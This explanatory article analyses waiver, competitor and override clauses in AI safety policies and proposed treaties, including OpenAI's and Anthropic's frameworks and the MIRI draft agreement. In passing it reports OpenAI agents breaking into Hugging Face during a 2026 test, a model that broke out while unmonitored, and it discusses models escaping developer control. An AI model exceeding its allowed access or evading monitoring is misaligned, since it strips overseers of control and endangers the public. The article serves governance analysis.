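# Waiver and Opt-Out Provisions in AI Safety Commitments

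## What a waiver is, and how it differs from amending, leaving or breaking a rule

A waiver is a decision that a rule will not apply in a given case or for a given time, while the rule itself stays in force. Clauses that permit waivers are common in existing and proposed rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), whether written by companies or governments. A developer's safety policy may let its leaders relax a safeguard, a statute may let an official excuse a firm from a duty, and a treaty may let its parties agree to an exception. Drafters include such clauses because they cannot foresee every case, and a rule that nobody can waive may do harm in a case they missed. The drawback is that how well the rule protects people then depends on how those with the power to waive it use that power.

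A treaty between two states might cap AI training runs at 10^24 FLOP "unless both agree otherwise". A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps in that computation. States might want such a cap because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and monitor.

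No such treaty exists. The agreement between the United States and China reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times, November 2026) concerns human involvement in military decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the figure of 10^24. This cap is low enough that requests for waivers would begin immediately, since the paper estimates DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about four times that amount.

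### Seven ways out of a cap

| Act | What happens to the rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | It stays in force but does not apply to one case, or for a limited time | Both states agree that one laboratory may carry out a single run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Exemption | It stays in force but does not reach a named class of cases or parties | Both agree that the cap does not cover weather-forecasting models |
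| Suspension | It stops operating for a period, then resumes | Both agree that the cap will not operate for six months |
| Amendment | New text replaces the old | The cap becomes 10^25 FLOP |
| Withdrawal | A party leaves the agreement | One state gives notice and goes, which leaves nobody for the other to owe the cap to |
| Expiry | It ends on a date fixed in the text | A ten-year term runs out and the states do not extend it |
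| Tolerated breach | It still applies, but a party breaks it and the other lets this pass | One state trains at 3 × 10^24 FLOP without asking; the other finds out and carries on as before |

Usage is not settled, especially for "waiver" and "exemption". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies use both words in various senses. It chose "waiver" for cases where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a legal requirement, and "exemption" where the authority is only implied. That distinction depends on the source of the authority and is of little use outside American administrative law. For AI rules, it is more useful to distinguish permission for a particular case from permission for a whole class. Whoever grants a waiver has considered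 at least one particular run, whereas an exemption for weather models also covers later runs that nobody has examined.

A time-limited waiver that covers every run is in effect a suspension, and treaty law sets out what states must do during one. The main source of that law is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since January 1980 and has 119 parties. Under its Article 72, states that suspend a treaty need not perform it toward each other during the suspension, but they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its return. A state that used the six months to move its chips out of the inspectors' sight would arguably breach that duty, but one that trained a very large model probably would not, even though the model would still exist when the cap came back.

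An amendment permanently changes a limit, such as a compute cap. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that raising the cap far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement, so the size of the new cap matters more than what the change is called.

If the two states do nothing, a cap with an end date expires, while a cap with a waiver clause continues to bind them. Withdrawal requires a decision, but one state can make it alone. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for both expiry and withdrawal. According to Finke, it had a fifteen-year term with the option of a five-year extension, and a party could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

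Tolerated breach is the hardest to tell from a waiver, because in both cases an onlooker sees a run above the cap and no protest. A waiver is granted before the run by those entitled to decide, whereas tolerance comes afterwards and may involve no decision at all. ACUS draws the same line when it limits its advice to releases granted in advance and leaves aside an agency's later choice not to enforce. A run above the cap would very likely be a "material breach", which under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The other state would then be entitled to suspend or end the treaty. Under Article 45, it loses that right if it knows the facts and, by its conduct, acquiesces in the treaty's continuing, and the cap still binds both states.

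### Who, on what grounds, by what procedure

Waiver clauses vary widely in who may waive the rule, on what grounds, and by what procedure, so a reader learns little from knowing only that a rule has one.

In the example, the power belongs to the two states jointly. If the wording were "unless either decides otherwise", the cap would be a statement of present intention that each state could revise by itself. Adding "and the inspectorate consents" would give a veto to a body outside the bargain. The grounds for a waiver may be narrow (the run is necessary to design a vaccine) or loose (the run is in the interest of both parties). Procedure covers what is required before the waiver takes effect, such as a written request, a risk assessment, a period for objections, an end date or publication. The example requires no grounds or procedure, and it leaves open whether the two states need a signed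 document or whether a telephone call between their leaders would be enough. A clause like this, which lets the parties set a rule aside by agreement with no required grounds, review, time limit or publication, is a bare override clause.

### What treaty law already allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires a good deal of justification and procedure from a state that acts alone, but hardly any from states that act together.

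Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Articles 54(b) and 57(b) let them end or suspend it, respectively, "at any time by consent of all the parties", after consulting any other states that have accepted the treaty but for which it is not yet in force. A treaty between two states normally has no such other states, so the words "unless both agree otherwise" give the two almost no power they lacked. The words may, however, change the form their agreement must take. Under Article 39, an amendment must follow the rules for concluding a treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, as an override clause arguably does. Officials might then lift the cap by an exchange of letters, where an amendment would have needed a new signature and perhaps ratification.

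With more signatories the clause does real legal work. Suppose that twenty states accept the cap and two of them want to release each other from it. Article 41 governs agreements by which some parties modify a treaty between themselves, and Article 58 governs agreements by which some parties suspend provisions of it, temporarily and between themselves. If the treaty neither provides for such a deal nor prohibits it, the deal must meet two conditions:

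- It must not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights or the performance of their obligations.
- It must not be incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty. In Article 41 the condition is that the deal must not relate to a provision "derogation from which is incompatible with the effective execution" of that object and purpose.

A private release from a compute cap would probably fail both conditions, since the other eighteen states limited their own training in return for everyone else's restraint. But neither condition applies if the treaty itself allows such releases, for example with the words "unless any two parties agree otherwise". The two states would then not have to show that their deal leaves the other eighteen unharmed, but they would still have to notify those states unless the drafters had removed that duty as well.

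It is harder for a state to leave a treaty on its own. If the treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 allows withdrawal because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the effect of the change is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to ...". A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

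Finke thinks the most likely case for Article 62 in an AI treaty is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That case seems to fit the article poorly, because anyone who negotiates a cap today foresees the danger, and the outsider's progress makes staying below 10^24 FLOP a greater disadvantage without making the obligation any larger. Under Articles 65 and 67, even a state with a sound claim must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections.

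It makes sense to let parties who agree do this easily if a bargain belongs to those who made it. Contract law starts from the same idea, and contract theorists have worked out in more detail where that idea fails.

### Default rules, mandatory rules and altering rules

A default rule applies unless those entitled to set it aside do so, while a mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a merchant's goods carry an implied warranty of "merchantability" (roughly, that they are fit for ordinary use). This warranty is a default because the seller and the buyer can contract out of it.

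In *Regulating Opt-Out*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres (2012) writes that theorists had long debated whether a given rule should be a default and what the default should be, but had neglected what parties must do to displace it. He uses the term "altering rules" for the necessary and sufficient conditions for replacing the default treatment with another. For example, a seller who wants to exclude the warranty of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" or an accepted substitute such as "with all faults". Much can depend on the altering rule. American states share a default against secretly recording a call, but California lifts it only if everyone on the line consents, while New York requires the consent of only one person. In the treaty example, the cap is the default and "unless both agree otherwise" is the altering rule.

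Altering rules can themselves be defaults. Ayres gives the example of Microsoft's Outlook, which warns users before they open an attachment but lets them untick a box to turn off the warning permanently. Treaties have the same weakness. If the two states had required ninety days' notice and a published risk assessment for every waiver, they could still agree to drop both requirements, because Article 39 lets them amend their treaty by agreement. Article 37 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets one limit. If a treaty gives a third state a right that the parties meant to be irrevocable without that state's consent, they cannot revoke it by themselves.

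According to Ayres, lawmakers usually justify a mandatory rule in one of two ways. One is that it prevents harm to people outside the contract, which economists call a negative externality. For instance, certain mortgage terms can add to risk across the financial system, and that risk falls on people who signed nothing. The other is that it protects a weaker party to the contract, such as a buyer who has not understood the terms the seller drafted. Consent is good evidence that setting a rule aside is harmless only when the people who consent understand the possible harm and are the ones who would bear it.

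Both justifications apply to the compute cap. If a run above 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, it endangers people everywhere, most of whom live outside whichever two states sign. These third parties bear the risk the rule guards against but have no say in waiving it. Weakness is less obvious between states, which have lawyers to negotiate for them, but a state that depends on the other for chips may find it hard to refuse a request for a waiver. Article 52 voids treaties procured by the threat or use of force but does not mention economic pressure.

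International law has some mandatory rules. Article 53 voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, which the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. Under Article 60(5), a breach by one party does not entitle the others to suspend the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect the human person. A compute cap has neither kind of protection. Two states can make it mandatory for their companies by legislation, but it remains a default rule between the states themselves.

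Ayres also describes a middle course, the "sticky default", which people can opt out of, but only with some trouble. In his example, 100 pairs of contracting parties would all like to replace a default term. The change is worth $5 to 80 of the pairs and $100 to the other 20, and each change costs outsiders $20. If opting out is free, every pair does it, and the net gain to society is 20 × $100 + 80 × $5 − 100 × $20 = $400. A mandatory rule yields no gain. If opting out costs $5.01, only the 20 pairs who value the change at $100 opt out, and the net gain is 20 × $100 − 20 × $20 − 20 × $5.01 = $1,499.80. If the harm to outsiders rises to $25 per change, free opt-out produces a net loss of $100, while the sticky default still yields a gain of $1,399.80.

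This is the best theoretical case for procedure in a waiver clause, because the trouble of a procedure screens out requests that are not worth much to those who make them. But it assumes, as the example does, that every opt-out does the same harm, and that may not hold for AI. The largest training runs plausibly promise the most to those who carry them out and also carry the most risk. If each of the 20 eager pairs caused $150 of harm, the sticky default would produce a loss of $1,100.20, and a mandatory rule would produce none. A waiver procedure for a compute cap would therefore have to examine the danger of each run, since a state's willingness to go through the paperwork is evidence only of how much it wants the run.

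Making it difficult to opt out does not always deter people, either. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) distinguish the mechanical effort of opting out from the effort of learning what one is opting out of. A default is sticky when opting out takes a lot of effort, but it can be "slippery" when learning about it does, because people opt out uninformed. A cap on training compute could plausibly be slippery, since few officials could assess its rationale for themselves and they might waive it without having judged the risk.

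## Company safety policies that let the company relax its own rules

An AI company writes its own safety policy, decides which models it covers and can revise it by its own procedures. Unlike a treaty, the policy has no other party that can object if the company ignores it, because the public is only a third party.

Under their policies, the large developers generally name capabilities that would make a model dangerous, test their models for them, and promise certain safeguards once a model has them. Several policies also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones.

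### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to "severe harm": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it is to "halt further development".

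Section 4.3 of the framework, on "marginal risk", qualifies these promises. It applies when another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, on three conditions:

- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
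- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it would take these steps before any adjustment. The framework does not specify when OpenAI must acknowledge the change, so a notice published weeks afterward might satisfy the framework but not the announcement.

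This provision is stricter than a bare override clause because it sets conditions and requires publication, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and may act without its participation. The board can reverse a decision, but no outsider has to confirm what the rival did or how much the adjustment increases the risk.

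Two of the conditions are also weaker than they look. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little danger, so the worse the rival's release is, the more easily OpenAI can meet the condition on overall risk. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly stronger ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

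Rivals' conduct can also affect how OpenAI judges its safeguards for ordinary releases. Section 4.2 requires the Safety Advisory Group, when deciding whether those safeguards are sufficient, to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known of rivals' safeguards. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard of sufficiency without OpenAI invoking section 4.3 or acknowledging an adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise it. A rival's new release does not, however, change whether a model counts as High for biological and chemical capability, because that threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

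### The framework under strain in 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

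Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, and that the company's policy committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thought the move broadly fitted the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The strict rule therefore had at least some force, and OpenAI did not cite the competitor clause.

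The rule's weak point was that a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard, possibly after the model is finished. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* and set out the stronger safeguards it required. Agence France-Presse reported that the rollout began two days later.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, saying that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". No new version appears to have come out by the end of November 2026. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new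 practices. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release but is not a new edition of the policy. The April 2025 clause therefore still seems to apply.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew the company's ability to comply. Anthropic later dropped this pledge, and PC Gamer quoted the sentence in its report, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

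Anthropic's pledge allowed exceptions from the start. The 2023 text let the company substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because the risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the United States government to regulate.

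Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy contains industry-wide recommendations, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and "Risk Reports" with provision for external review. Its commitments related to competitors are in an appendix, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

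Over three versions, the circumstances that would excuse Anthropic from its strictest rule went from a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, to a careless competitor, to a close race. The last change also replaced a waiver with an exemption. Under the 2024 footnote, somebody would have had to decide to waive the rule and explain the decision. The pause rule in the third version applies only to a company with a clear lead, so a company in a close race does not have to decide or announce anything.

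GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. First, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If it slowed down to build safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

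Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong replied that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

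Karnofsky is right that an exception existed from the start. But the 2023 exception was for an emergency clearly different from ordinary competition, so readers had little reason to expect that the company could relax the rule in a close race. The commenter's complaint seems fair for the 2023 text and weaker for the October 2024 version, where the footnote gave the condition plainly.

The argument about incentives is the better of the two, and it does not depend on rivals. Any policy that burdens a company when it reports a danger gives the company a reason to look less hard. Companies can also miss dangers through honest error. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that broke out because the company had underestimated it. Removing the burden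 would remove the bad incentive, but it would also remove the protection. The obvious remedy is to have somebody else decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports goes part of the way toward that.

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. Because these delays are voluntary, the company can end them when it chooses, whereas the old pledge, despite its exceptions,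 tied the end of a pause to the completion of safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presents its mitigations as recommendations for the industry as a whole, arguing that they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It adds that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. The framework has no procedure for relaxing safeguards in response to competitors, but this statement has a similar effect. It leaves more room than OpenAI's clause because it has no defined trigger, so Google DeepMind could rely on it without pointing to any particular rival or release.

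Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, takes rivals into account at an earlier stage. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold and could not be made safe enough, but a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a competitor's model enables the same scenario, Meta's arguably no longer does so uniquely, and the promise to stop does not apply. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its own test of whether a risk is new, but fixed the comparison at tools from around 2021, so a rival's later release does not automatically loosen the rule.

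The three clauses that speak openly of other developers compare as follows.

| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
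| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group; the board may reverse | The company | The company |
| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation of the trigger, and an assessment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | None specified | None specified |
| Public notice | Acknowledgement of the change, and information showing that safeguards still exceed the rival's | Acknowledgement of the overall level of risk | None specified |
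| Duration | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Way back to the stricter rule | None | None, though Anthropic would press for regulation | None |

The last two rows matter most to whether the rule lasts. A company that relaxed its safeguards under any of these clauses could leave them relaxed after the rival corrected its conduct, and in practice that would be hard to distinguish from a permanent amendment.

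### Using a clause and rewriting the policy

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by the end of November 2026. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, which requires public acknowledgement. It is weaker evidence about companies whose clauses require no notice, and it doesn't show how much rivals' releases have influenced companies' ordinary judgements about whether their safeguards are sufficient.

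Companies have rewritten their policies instead of using these clauses. In February 2026 Anthropic did not rely on its 2024 footnote, although its stated reason for the new version of its policy, the behaviour of other developers, was much the same as the reason behind the footnote. To use the footnote, it would have had to conclude that a particular competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, and posed a serious risk to the world, and then admit that its own models added to the danger. Rewriting the policy required neither, which probably explains why the clauses go unused.

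The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's framework, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them, as with any other decision. A rewrite does not have to meet any of the three conditions in section 4.3, and could remove section 4.3 itself. Ayres's observation that the rules for opting out can themselves be defaults applies fully here, because OpenAI can change its rules without anyone else's agreement.

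In the April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI took persuasion, the ability of a model to change people's beliefs and actions, off its list of tracked capabilities. This change did not depend on a rival acting carelessly. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and called for solutions at the level of society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unpersuasive and pointed out that the earlier version had set a Critical threshold for content able to convince almost anyone. Fortune reported that, as a result, a mandatory test had become optional.

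Publishing changes is the main check on companies that rewrite their own safety policies. OpenAI attached a list of changes to the second version of its policy. Anthropic keeps a changelog, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". When readers found unclear language in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company published two clarifications in April 2026. Such records let outsiders see changes to the rules, usually after they have been made.

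California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company that relaxes a safeguard without a competitor clause may therefore breach its own framework and, with it, the statute. Having such a clause may keep the company in compliance, a legal use the clause lacked when the policies were purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with the California act and with European requirements. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

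### Does one company's restraint achieve anything?

All these clauses are based on the claim that a company that keeps its safeguards while rivals drop theirs puts itself at a serious disadvantage and protects hardly anyone. The disadvantage is real. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors, and a rival without monitoring can use that computing power for something else. According to eWeek, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Verge that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

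Whether a company's restraint protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. In the case of misuse, someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least guarded model that is good enough. If a rival already offers one, safeguards on other models do little to stop them. The companies' argument for relaxing their rules is therefore strong for misuse, though not complete, because the unguarded model may be less capable or harder to get.

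The risk is different when a model escapes its developer's control, because each careless developer adds another chance of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year with safeguards and a 5% chance without them, and that these chances are independent.

| Developers that drop their safeguards | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
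|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| One | 8.7% |
| Four | 19.4% |
| All five | 22.6% |

When four developers have already dropped their safeguards, the fifth still lowers the risk by about 3.3 percentage points by keeping its own, compared with about 3.8 points if the other four had kept theirs. In this example, rivals' carelessness only slightly reduces the benefit of restraint. The real probabilities are unknown and probably not independent, but the argument that restraint is futile fails for any danger that each developer creates separately.

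OpenAI's clause does not distinguish the two cases. The framework treats malicious users and misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as separate sources of harm with separate safeguards, but section 4.3 permits an adjustment across a whole capability area. A rival's failure to block malicious users could in principle lead OpenAI to relax its controls on misaligned models as well, although the condition on overall risk should prevent this if applied honestly.

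Anthropic argues that a careful company does more good at the front, where it can study the most advanced models and influence others, than it would by pausing. Amodei gives some evidence of this influence in a November 2026 essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi replies that by racing toward superintelligence Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts. If so, losing a clear lead is a poor reason to give up a safeguard. Anthropic's argument also depends on the company being more careful than the rivals it wants to stay ahead of, which every developer can believe of itself.

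### How one defector could release the rest

If every developer has a competitor clause, a single careless release can loosen everyone's rules. Suppose the five developers above keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale, under policies like OpenAI's, and a sixth company with no policy releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. Each of the five may then go down to 3. Each can argue, perhaps sincerely, that its own change adds little to the overall risk, because the sixth company's model is already available, as are models from the others that have lowered their safeguards. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether OpenAI's own adjustment meaningfully raises the risk, and it doesn't cover the combined effect of every developer making the same adjustment.

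For dangers that each developer creates separately, the companies that follow another in dropping safeguards can together add more risk than the first company did. In the five-developer illustration, the first company to drop its safeguards adds 3.8 percentage points of risk, and the other four add another 13.9 if they all follow.

OpenAI's clause requires safeguards to stay above the rival's, so the five could not undercut the sixth. The other clauses set no floor. A company with wording like Google DeepMind's could respond by lowering its safeguards to 1, and OpenAI's clause would then permit a 2, because it makes no exception for a rival that relaxed its safeguards in response to someone else. These reductions would not reverse automatically. If the sixth company raised its safeguards to 8, the others would have no duty to follow, and each could cite the rest as its reason for staying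 low.

A false alarm could start the same process, because companies see only part of one another's safeguards. OpenAI reduces this risk for itself by requiring rigorous confirmation before it relaxes its own rules. But if another company relaxed its safeguards because of a rumour, that change would be real, so OpenAI could confirm it and then relax its own.

The clauses still have some merit. A company that expects rivals to match any relaxation has less to gain by relaxing first, and naval treaties have used escalator clauses on a similar principle. But matching deters only a company that cares about keeping its advantage and expects rivals to notice. The harm from matching also falls largely on people outside the industry. A more modest defence is that a conditional promise may be the only kind a company will keep. Anthropic's promise to pause, which lasted about 29 months, lends this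 some support.

### Joint commitments: Seoul and the White House

A joint promise by all the developers might avoid the problem. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text has no competitor exception or withdrawal clause.

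The commitments give companies other ways to limit their obligations. They are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate. Companies may change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish updates with their reasons. They may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

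The competitor clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, because a risk that a company judges intolerable does not become tolerable when a rival takes it too. A company can reconcile the two only by defining its thresholds in terms of the risk it adds to what others have already created, and those thresholds then change whenever rivals change the existing level of risk.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's report on the signing describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company does not need an exit clause to stop complying. An auditor could make it harder for a company to depart from its policy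 unnoticed. But if the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own rules, safeguards relaxed under a competitor clause would pass.

Both companies that slowed down in 2026 have since asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Scripps News reported that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, which goes further than the accord. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argued for shared standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage, and said that pausing had hurt the company's competitive position. If a national law imposed such standards, a domestic rival could no longer lawfully trigger a competitor clause, though a foreign one still could.

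## Overrides by mutual agreement in proposed AI pauses and treaties

Binding both American and foreign developers would require an agreement between governments, especially those of the United States and China. Two proposals describe how such an agreement might work, one as a draft legal text and the other as a year-by-year story. Both would let the two governments loosen the limits together, but they differ in what else must happen first.

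### Permission to train under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft text, the November 2025 agreement that proposes the cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI wants governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody can build it safely. A coalition of states would run the agreement through two bodies. The Executive Council would set policy by consensus, and the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General, would maintain the technical rules and coordinate monitoring. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of just those two.

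The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip made for AI, could do that much computation in about a week, and cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must then approve the run in writing.
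- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement prohibits the run. Models that existed before the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

In the middle band, either inspector may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft gives no other criteria for approving or refusing a run. It also sets no deadline, so a state can block a rival's run by never answering. Even after both have signed, the technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

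Runs above 10^24 FLOP need a carveout, which the technical body may authorise for medical uses, driverless cars, tests of a model's safety, or anything else the Director-General considers safe. The technical body oversees these runs. A carveout can also create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band, but the draft doesn't make clear whether that presumption replaces the two inspectors' signatures.

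A carveout stands unless one of the two governments on the Council vetoes it, and neither has to vote for it. It needs no end date and doesn't have to be published. This is still stricter than a clause that requires only the two governments' consent, because a specialist must first judge the activity safe. The value of that judgement depends on the Director-General's independence, which is limited because the Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them.

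The draft also allows approval after the fact. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, but the technical body may then let the run resume. A company that broke the limit could therefore receive permission it never requested, and the draft lists no grounds for granting it.

### Changing the thresholds themselves

The technical body can change the thresholds for everyone, subject to the same veto. In an emergency, the Director-General can change them immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

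The drafters probably had stricter limits in mind, but the wording also covers looser ones, and a government might argue that it urgently needed a bigger model to defend against cyberattacks. Thirty days would be more than enough time to train one, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half its rated speed performs 10^24 FLOP in about 2.3 days and almost thirteen times as much in thirty. As with a suspension, the model would still exist after the change expired. Each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, though it is unclear whether a veto could end the change before the thirty days were up.

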